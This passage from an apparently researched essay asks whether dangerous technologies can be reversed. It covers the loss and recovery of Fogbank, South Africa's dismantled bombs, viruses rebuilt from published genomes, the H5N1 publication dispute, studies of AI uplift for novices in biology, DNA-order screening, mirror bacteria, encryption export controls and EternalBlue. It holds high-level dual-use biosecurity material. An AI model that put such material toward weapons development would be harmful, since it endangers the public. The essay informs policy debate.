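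MacKenzie and Spinardi also feared accidental uninvention in countries that kept their weapons but stopped testing them. The United States stopped in 1992 and began to spend heavily on stockpile stewardship, which uses simulation and laboratory experiments to judge whether aging warheads still work. Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke reassessed the danger in a 2012 study that Ritchie (2023) discusses in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. They describe stewardship as a kind of repair, in which the laboratories rebuilt their equipment and also changed how they produce knowledge about weapons, relying on modeling instead of explosions. They argue that people have to keep maintaining and revising this knowledge, and that just keeping the warheads as they are takes great effort. This suggests that a rich state can avoid accidental uninvention as long as it keeps funding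 the work.

### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank, whose composition and purpose are secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s for warheads including the W76, which submarines carry on their missiles. Production had stopped by the early 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, decided it needed Fogbank again to extend the W76's life.

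According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the makers had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or moved on. The government had also dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

NNSA knew making Fogbank was one of the program's biggest risks. It planned to open a new factory early, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime and look into a substitute that would be easier to make. The factory opened about a year late, and for a time the money for the pilot plant went to other programs. The agency dropped the substitute at first, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

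In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches of the material. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby

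According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos, staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but the new material was too pure. The warhead needed an impurity found in the original, so NNSA had to revise the process to put it back.

Evidently the records did not show that the impurity mattered, and the original makers may not have known. If they didn't, this was not even tacit knowledge, because nobody had noticed why the old process worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a similar warning from inside the weapons complex, that its people had "never known enough about every detail" to specify everything that might be important.

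In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe, though it admitted that retirements had complicated the work. The Center itself thought the auditors had found terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. This view has some support, since the program was delayed by almost exactly as long as the factory's opening. But the recipe was at best incomplete, because it produced the wrong material.

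NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* recalls that people had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads, and says that making it again only took some emphasis on the work. But recovery took about eight years from the decision to restart, although NNSA spent much of that time building the factory. The agency also had some records, a pilot plant and old warheads that still contained the original material. A country rebuilding an entire weapons program after two generations would have fewer of these advantages.

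### South Africa's dismantlement

South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. By 1989 it had completed six bombs and was working on a seventh. The bombs used the simplest design, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that the program took some shortcuts. This makes it a partial example of the cruder route to a bomb that they could not rule out.

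F. W. de Klerk, who became president of South Africa in 1989, ordered the country's nuclear weapons program closed. By the end of 1991 workers had taken the bombs apart, melted down the uranium, and destroyed the main non-nuclear components and the design documents. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal the program until March 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked his account against the operating records of the enrichment plant, which the government had kept. They also made sure workers disabled the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

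South Africa kept the uranium under IAEA safeguards and later used some of it to make medical isotopes. Outside experts have estimated that about 220 kg remains, enough for several simple bombs. The government also could not erase what its former staff knew. In 2004 South African police found equipment for Libya's planned centrifuge plant at a factory south of Johannesburg. Investigators linked it to the Khan network, and some of the businessmen and engineers involved had worked for or supplied South Africa's own enrichment program.

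South Africa could therefore build a simple bomb again more easily than most countries could build their first, even though many of the original staff must have retired or died. Its governments have shown no sign of wanting to. The wars on its borders that had helped justify the program were ending when de Klerk closed it, and South Africa has since become a prominent supporter of nuclear disarmament.

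### Taking apart a whole system

Nick Ritchie, who studies nuclear politics at the University of York, includes a change of motive like this in his account of irreversible disarmament. He describes a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as these elements decay and the links between them break.

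Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology but keep everything else in place, so they can restart fairly easily. In strong decline, the materials and the people who knew how to use them are gone, and recovery is possible but very difficult. Fogbank had come close to strong decline, while South Africa's program lost its bombs and institutions but kept its most valuable material.

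Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s, which drifted toward disarmament without choosing to. After the Soviet collapse, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons and ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers. Safety and environmental problems shut down factories. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado ended production of one type of warhead, and officials at the time estimated that moving the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. The government had to intervene to stop the decline.

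The United States had less success in staying ready to test. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to remain able to carry out an underground test within two to three years of a decision. Ritchie cites a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which found that the country would struggle to do so because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought that the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". The preparation time also depends on the test's purpose. In 2017 the department allowed 6 to 10 months for a simple test with waived procedures, but five years for a test to develop a new capability.

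If a state with thousands of warheads and a large budget found this hard, disarmed states would probably find it harder to stay ready to rearm. But Ritchie does not think any process can guarantee irreversibility. A state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, and a state could increase it by closing civilian nuclear plants as well as military ones.

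In all these cases, neglect and dismantlement made the capability slower and more expensive to recover, but some of the knowledge survived. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a program without stopping it. The delay can still be valuable. They suggest that in a world with good intelligence and open borders, other states might detect an attempt to rebuild the bomb before it succeeded, especially if the builders had to produce new fissile material.

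## Viruses rebuilt from published genomes

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which states can guard, but a virus is little more than a genome, the genetic instructions for making more of it, wrapped in protein. Scientists can read a genome as a string of letters and publish it like any other text. Before they could also build a genome from those letters, a virus was gone for good once no person or animal carried it and no laboratory had a sample. Now a sufficiently skilled laboratory may be able to remake a virus from its published genome, so destroying the last sample might not eliminate it permanently.

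### Three reconstructions

In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, virologists at Stony Brook University, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, without using any natural virus. The work took about three years, and the US Department of Defense paid about $300,000 for it. The team wanted to show that it was possible, partly to warn governments that expected to stop vaccinating once polio was gone. The geneticist Craig Venter called the work irresponsible, and some members of Congress backed a resolution criticizing its publication in *Science*. Many virologists complained instead that people in the field already knew it could be done. A year later Venter's team took two weeks to build a slightly smaller virus that infects only bacteria.

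The second virus, which caused the influenza pandemic of 1918, really had disappeared. The pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, but nobody at the time knew how to isolate the virus, so no laboratory had kept it. Jeffery Taubenberger and his colleagues at a US military pathology institute spent about nine years recovering its genome from preserved autopsy tissue and a body buried in Alaskan permafrost. In 2005 government scientists used the sequence to make live virus, hoping to learn why it had been so deadly.

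Before *Science* published the results, health officials asked for a last-minute review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government. The board unanimously supported publication, and the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that he would have published even if it had objected. In the *New York Times*, the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" because they considered it the design of a weapon. An escape of the virus would probably be less deadly than the original pandemic because most people today have some immunity to related flu viruses, but nobody knows how much less.

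The third was horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox that does not infect people. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, explains that Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid scientists at the University of Alberta to recreate it as the basis for a new smallpox vaccine. They worked from the genome sequence of a virus found in a Mongolian horse in 1976. Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published the result in January 2018. *Science* had reported in 2017 that the work took about six months and cost about $100,000.

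| Virus | Published | Genome length | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poliovirus | 2002 | About 7,500 letters | About 3 years | About $300,000 |
| 1918 influenza | 2005 | About 13,500 letters | About 9 years to recover the sequence | No widely reported total |
| Horsepox | 2018 | About 212,000 letters | About 6 months | About $100,000 |

Rebuilding poliovirus cost about $40 per letter of its genome. Rebuilding horsepox 16 years later cost about 47 cents per letter, an 85-fold fall. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same expenses, but money no longer seems to have been much of a barrier.

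The horsepox team's critics disagreed about what was wrong with the project. Koblentz thought the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that publishing the process made it easier to recreate smallpox. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in that risk, but he had been the horsepox paper's academic editor and so was partly defending his own decision. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, examined both sides, and their correction to the article clarified that the horsepox paper might help only people who were already experienced. That is only partly reassuring, because experienced people are the most likely to succeed.

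Evans had told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee about the synthesis in 2016, and the press had reported it, so by 2018 a journal could have withheld the details but not the fact that the synthesis had worked.

### The last smallpox stocks

The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples of variola, the smallpox virus, or sent them to one of two sites, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. In 1990 WHO's advisers planned to have scientists sequence the virus and then destroy the stocks by the end of 1993. The scientists published the sequence, but the destruction was repeatedly postponed.

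WHO's member states have agreed since 1996 that the smallpox virus stocks should be destroyed, but they have not agreed on a date. Dawn reported that about 20 countries at their 2011 meeting, including Iran and Malaysia, wanted immediate destruction, while the European Union, Canada and China supported a proposal to delay the decision. The laboratories at Vector and in Atlanta still hold the virus, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list a visit to Vector in November 2025 and one to Atlanta that ended in May 2026.

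The published genome of variola, the smallpox virus, supports arguments both for keeping the remaining stocks and for destroying them. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accept that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for variola, and say that guarding the known stocks is therefore no longer enough. For people who want to keep the virus, this is a reason to continue using it to test drugs and vaccines. In The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, the writer and physician Gareth Williams argues for destruction because researchers hardly need the intact virus now that so many genomes have been sequenced. Researchers could presumably make the virus again if they ever needed it.

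Destroying the stocks would at least prevent an accident or theft at those two laboratories, and someone who steals live virus doesn't have to rebuild it. But other samples might still exist elsewhere. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of variola from the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive.

Published genome sequences also help to stop diseases. WHO's variola committee credited the worldwide sharing of the COVID-19 virus's genome with speeding up tests and vaccines. A laboratory in one country rebuilt the virus from its sequence before doctors there had reported any cases.

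### The H5N1 dispute

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began before publication, whereas the arguments over polio and the 1918 flu were mostly about papers already in print. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Until then, scientists had not known whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals this way.

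Late in 2011 the NSABB asked both teams to publish their conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* later called this request unprecedented. The board wanted to release the existence proof, so health officials would take the threat seriously, while holding back explicit knowledge. But some scientists needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and the government had no good system for sharing them with only those scientists.

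At a WHO meeting in February 2012, the two teams presented unpublished data, and they then revised their papers. At the end of March the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. In the revised papers, the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations might help surveillance. The majority also feared that withholding the results would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

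The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus seemed as dangerous as the original strain and that someone could misuse the paper in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along another path and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain in time. Both groups agreed that some information would be too dangerous to publish, so the vote depended largely on what these particular viruses could do.

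The US government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April, Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license before he could send his paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Leading flu researchers had voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment. CIDRAP News' *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports that 40 of them ended the moratorium about a year after it began. The board thought that reviewers should look for such risks early in a project, long before there is a manuscript.

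### Skill and organization

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thinks debates like these give too much weight to information. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi do about the bomb, that tacit knowledge matters a great deal, and so does an organization in which people can pass it on. Living material also varies more than metal, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another.

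The Soviet biological weapons program, the largest in history, employed tens of thousands of people and did produce weapons. But when it moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff needed years to get the plant working, even with written procedures and experienced colleagues from older sites. Secrecy slowed the program further because teams could not freely learn from one another.

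Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, had much less success with biological weapons. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin but caused no known casualties. The anthrax it spread in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines. Its chemical weapons were more effective, and in 1995 its nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway.

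Neither case is much evidence about contagious viruses, since anthrax and botulinum toxin do not normally spread from person to person and an attacker has to produce enough to reach every victim. The FBI concluded that a single US Army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, an attacker doesn't always need a working organization, but the case still supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of skill, because the scientist had decades of experience.

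Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge altogether. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. One success with explosives is weak evidence about growing viruses, but it shows that a determined amateur can learn more from instructions than experts might expect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that "tacit knowledge" can mean almost any laboratory know-how, much of it basic, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

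### Can AI supply the skill?

The largest experiment on this question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text cannot convey.

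Only nine people finished, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though these differences could be due to chance. Bad advice may also explain the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was much of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date, although more accurate advice may not help a novice who can't carry it out.

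Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the article *Bio hazards* that a user who needs a model's help won't know when the model is wrong. This problem should shrink as models make fewer mistakes.

AI has helped more on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. One would expect this gap between the two studies if AI is better at supplying explicit knowledge than tacit knowledge.

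Machines may eventually take over some of the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments with DNA. People built and stocked the lab and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. But the person requesting an experiment doesn't need the skill to carry it out. According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, people have predicted such "de-skilling" with each new biotechnology since the 1980s, and technology was not the main obstacle in past weapons programs. That history is a good reason to wait for evidence, but AI agents, unlike earlier tools, can answer a novice's questions.

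### Screening DNA orders

A published genome cannot be withdrawn, but someone who wants to build a virus from it still needs synthetic DNA. Most laboratories buy theirs from specialist companies, which can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a dangerous sequence. These checks control an input, as restrictions on uranium do, but DNA is much harder to control because ordinary research uses it constantly and some laboratories have benchtop machines that make it.

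American rules on screening have changed repeatedly. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and an executive order in 2023 led to a requirement for federally funded researchers. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the resulting screening framework, but more than 400 days later Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

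The replacement policy was issued on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that a screener has not authorized. Researchers or whole institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

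The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could change it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert cited in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, notes that it applies only to newly sold machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories. She also warns that people can alter organisms without ordering long stretches of synthetic DNA.

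Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate version would have the government require DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Neither bill has become law. An American law would not bind suppliers that don't sell in the United States, but Hopkins thinks foreign companies might adopt screening to sell to the US market (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

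### Mirror life

Biologists have also tried to stop the creation of mirror bacteria before anyone is able to make them. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed mirror-image forms. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability to do so at least a decade away.

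In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, as do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape them all, infecting people, animals and plants and spreading through the environment. It might be possible to treat people, but WHO thinks it probably would not be possible to protect every affected species.

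Some of the 38 had been working toward mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up that work after considering the risks. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for research to design and build mirror cells.

Not everyone accepts the warning. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported a criticism that the scientists had said too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody is near building a mirror organism or knows how one would behave. That uncertainty is real, but it is also a reason not to find out by making one, because no one could retrieve a mirror bacterium that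 had spread.

Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than it was with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the bomb already existed when experts raised the alarm, and that it gave its owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria seem to offer little, since their main proposed use is making mirror-image molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make in other ways. Like Bostrom's Szilard, the scientists had to publicize a dangerous idea to argue against it, but nobody could act on it yet.

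Institutions have responded mostly with advice. At a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, quotes a biosecurity expert disappointed that major scientific institutions had not put one in place. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for agreed "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to start now on laws and treaties because they take a long time.

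Scientists still disagree about where research toward mirror organisms should stop. Nearly everyone wants research on mirror molecules for drugs to continue, but some of it could also bring a mirror organism closer. Some scientists would stop at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. The UN board warns that as laboratories produce more of the parts, the remaining work will become cheaper and more people will be able to attempt it.

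## Encryption software and a leaked government exploit

Software is explicit knowledge that a computer can use directly. Running a downloaded program takes no fissile material or synthetic DNA, and often little skill, so software ought to be especially hard to recall. The US government lost control of both strong encryption and EternalBlue, a hacking tool that leaked in 2017. Strong encryption spread around the world despite two decades of attempts to contain it, and most people are better off for that. EternalBlue helped cause billions of dollars of damage, but Windows users could protect themselves by installing a free update.

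### A secret discovery and its rediscovery

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient had to agree on a secret key in advance, and armed forces struggled to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought this was unavoidable. He changed his mind after he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterward. The scheme was impractical, but it showed him that secure communication was possible without a shared secret. He realized that written messages could work in a similar way, and in 1970 he proved it in an internal report, using imaginary look-up tables far too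 large to build.

The mathematician Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, within about six weeks of joining GCHQ. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he did most of the work in one evening and hadn't quite realized how many colleagues had already failed. Some of them had thought the idea was crazy.

His method uses two large prime numbers, which are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. The version now in use, called RSA, differs from his only slightly. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. To send the number 7, the sender raises it to the third power to get 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, the original message. The private key is 27, which works because 3 × 27 =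 81, and 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Someone who knows the two primes can easily find the private key, but nobody has published a practical way to find it without them when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the method but decided not to use it, because the necessary hardware would have been slow and expensive. Meanwhile, researchers outside government were working on the same problem. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, independently thought of a related scheme in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, described RSA in 1977.

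None of them knew about the British work, which GCHQ revealed only in 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts accept that GCHQ made the discovery first. GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but outsiders found an equivalent one less than four years after he did. Unlike later bomb builders, they did not have the help of knowing that it could be done. The timing was probably not a coincidence, since the spread of computer networks was giving civilians their own reasons to want encryption.

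American officials could still try to slow publication. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned the main society of electrical engineers that publishing cryptography research might break weapons export laws. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper, which thousands of people had requested after *Scientific American* described it, but started again within months.

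### PGP

In 1977 few people owned a computer that could run RSA, but by 1991 an ordinary home computer could. That year Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, for encrypting email and files. PGP saved time by encrypting each message with a faster conventional method and using RSA only to send the key.

In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) describes how he released the encryption program PGP in June 1991. One friend posted it on Peacenet, a network used by political activists worldwide. Another posted it to Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups, and marked the message "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label had little effect because Usenet automatically copied messages between computers in many countries. Volunteers then improved the program, and Zimmermann (2021) recalls that a much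 stronger version was available in ten foreign languages by September 1992.

US law classed strong encryption as a munition. Exporting it without a license could mean up to 51 months in prison, as Arthur reported in the *Independent*. Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, and a grand jury began to examine the case. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann believes that the investigation made PGP more popular, much as the government's lawsuit had drawn attention to the hydrogen bomb article. Convicting him would not have retrieved any copies of PGP, though it might have discouraged other programmers.

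In 1995, during the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book. A year earlier, the State Department had decided that a cryptography textbook could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk containing the book's code needed a license.

In 1997, European volunteers spent more than 1,000 hours scanning over 6,000 pages of printed source code for a later version of PGP and correcting the errors. The claim in Phreak FM (2026) that anyone abroad could have bought the earlier PGP book, scanned it and had working code within hours is therefore too optimistic. But the volunteers had to do this work only once, and afterward everyone else could download the result.

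### Bernstein's lawsuit and the new rules

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Snuffle turned a hash function, a kind of program that Americans could export freely, into an encryption program, which required a license to export. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. Officials then said they had never meant to restrict the paper, but they still restricted the code.

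A federal court held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government moved most encryption controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department that December, but the court ruled against the new regulations too, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* recounts. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that the rules operated as a "prepublication licensing scheme". The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

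The appeals court withdrew its decision in Bernstein's favor so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed the rules again before the panel could do so. From January 2000, companies could sell ordinary encryption products with keys of any length in most countries after a single government review. Anyone could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuit put pressure on officials, but it can't have been the only reason they gave way.

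### Why the export controls failed

By 2000, American export controls covered only part of the supply of encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign programmers could download American code or write their own from published papers. Because the controls bound only American sellers, they mostly made those sellers less competitive.

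Cheaper computers weakened export controls by letting ordinary people run strong encryption and by making the weak encryption that companies were allowed to export easier to break. For much of the 1990s, American browsers for foreign customers used 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found one by trying possible keys for eight days on about 120 otherwise idle computers. Using the 128-bit keys in the domestic version takes only a little more computation, but an attacker has about 3 × 10^26 times as many keys to try.

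Commercial demand also grew quickly. Banks and online shops needed encryption that customers could trust, and software companies did not want to keep producing a weaker version for foreign customers. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Governments had no comparable reason to want nuclear weapons to spread, so they were more willing to maintain controls on them.

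The controls did delay strong encryption in mass-market products, which presumably helped the NSA. But they also left a weakness that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could sometimes make a modern browser use them.

Encryption now protects online payments, medical records and private conversations. Criminals use it too, and police forces complain that it hides evidence, but few people who work on security would want to undo its spread. According to IBTimes UK, GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, said in 2016 that encryption should not be weakened or banned, though he wanted technology companies to cooperate more with intelligence agencies. GCHQ had once kept the method secret. The internet would probably be more dangerous if American officials had managed to keep strong encryption to themselves, so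 an irreversible release can be a good one.

### EternalBlue

Extortionists also benefited from public-key encryption. Their programs, called ransomware, encrypt a victim's files so that only the extortionist has the key. In 2017 somebody combined ransomware with EternalBlue, an NSA program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows.

Former NSA employees told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the group published EternalBlue.

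| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch | Estimated worldwide damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | |
| 12 May | WannaCry attack begins | 59 | $4 billion to $8 billion |
| 27 June | NotPetya attack begins | 105 | About $10 billion |

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run public health services, and hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted most of the outbreak within hours by registering a web address he had found in the worm's code, not knowing that the worm would stop spreading if the address existed.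 Other people could still build new worms around EternalBlue.

The same governments blamed Russian military hackers for NotPetya, which was launched through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. It soon spread beyond Ukraine to companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. The $10 billion total is a White House estimate. Like the figures for WannaCry, it is rough because much of the cost was lost business.

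Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem, because a thief can fire each missile only once, while EternalBlue's new owners could use it repeatedly and still give it away. Hacking tools can also spread without a leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of other NSA tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The group may have copied the tools after seeing them used in an attack.

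### What patching could do

Nobody could recall EternalBlue, but it worked only against computers that still had the flaw. Those computers were something like a bottleneck input, but unusually, the potential victims controlled the supply, and each owner who installed the patch reduced it slightly.

Patching can therefore do a lot of good without being complete, because a computer keeps its patch even if others never get one. A few surviving copies of a file, by contrast, can undo a recall. NotPetya showed one limit to the benefit of partial patching. Once inside a company's network, it could also spread by stealing passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

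Two months after the patch came out, many computers still did not have it. Some ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer normally updated, and the company released a free patch for it only after WannaCry struck. But most of the infected machines in the English health service ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available all along. Organizations often have reasons to wait. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), security teams may need to test an update to check that it won't crash their systems, and many updates require them to shut something down. A hospital can't always shut down a scanner at short notice. Other organizations don't know about every computer they own.

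These delays kept EternalBlue useful for years. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at several factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, after staff connected a new machine without checking it for viruses. In 2019, internet scans still found more than a million computers that appeared vulnerable. According to Axios, most cyberattacks still use known flaws that the victims have not patched.

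Large organizations have become faster at installing patches. SecurityWeek cites an estimate from the AI company Anthropic that a Windows patch typically reaches 90% of the devices an organization manages within seven days, although some machines don't restart to finish installing it until day 11. If everyone had patched that quickly in 2017, WannaCry could have infected few computers.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

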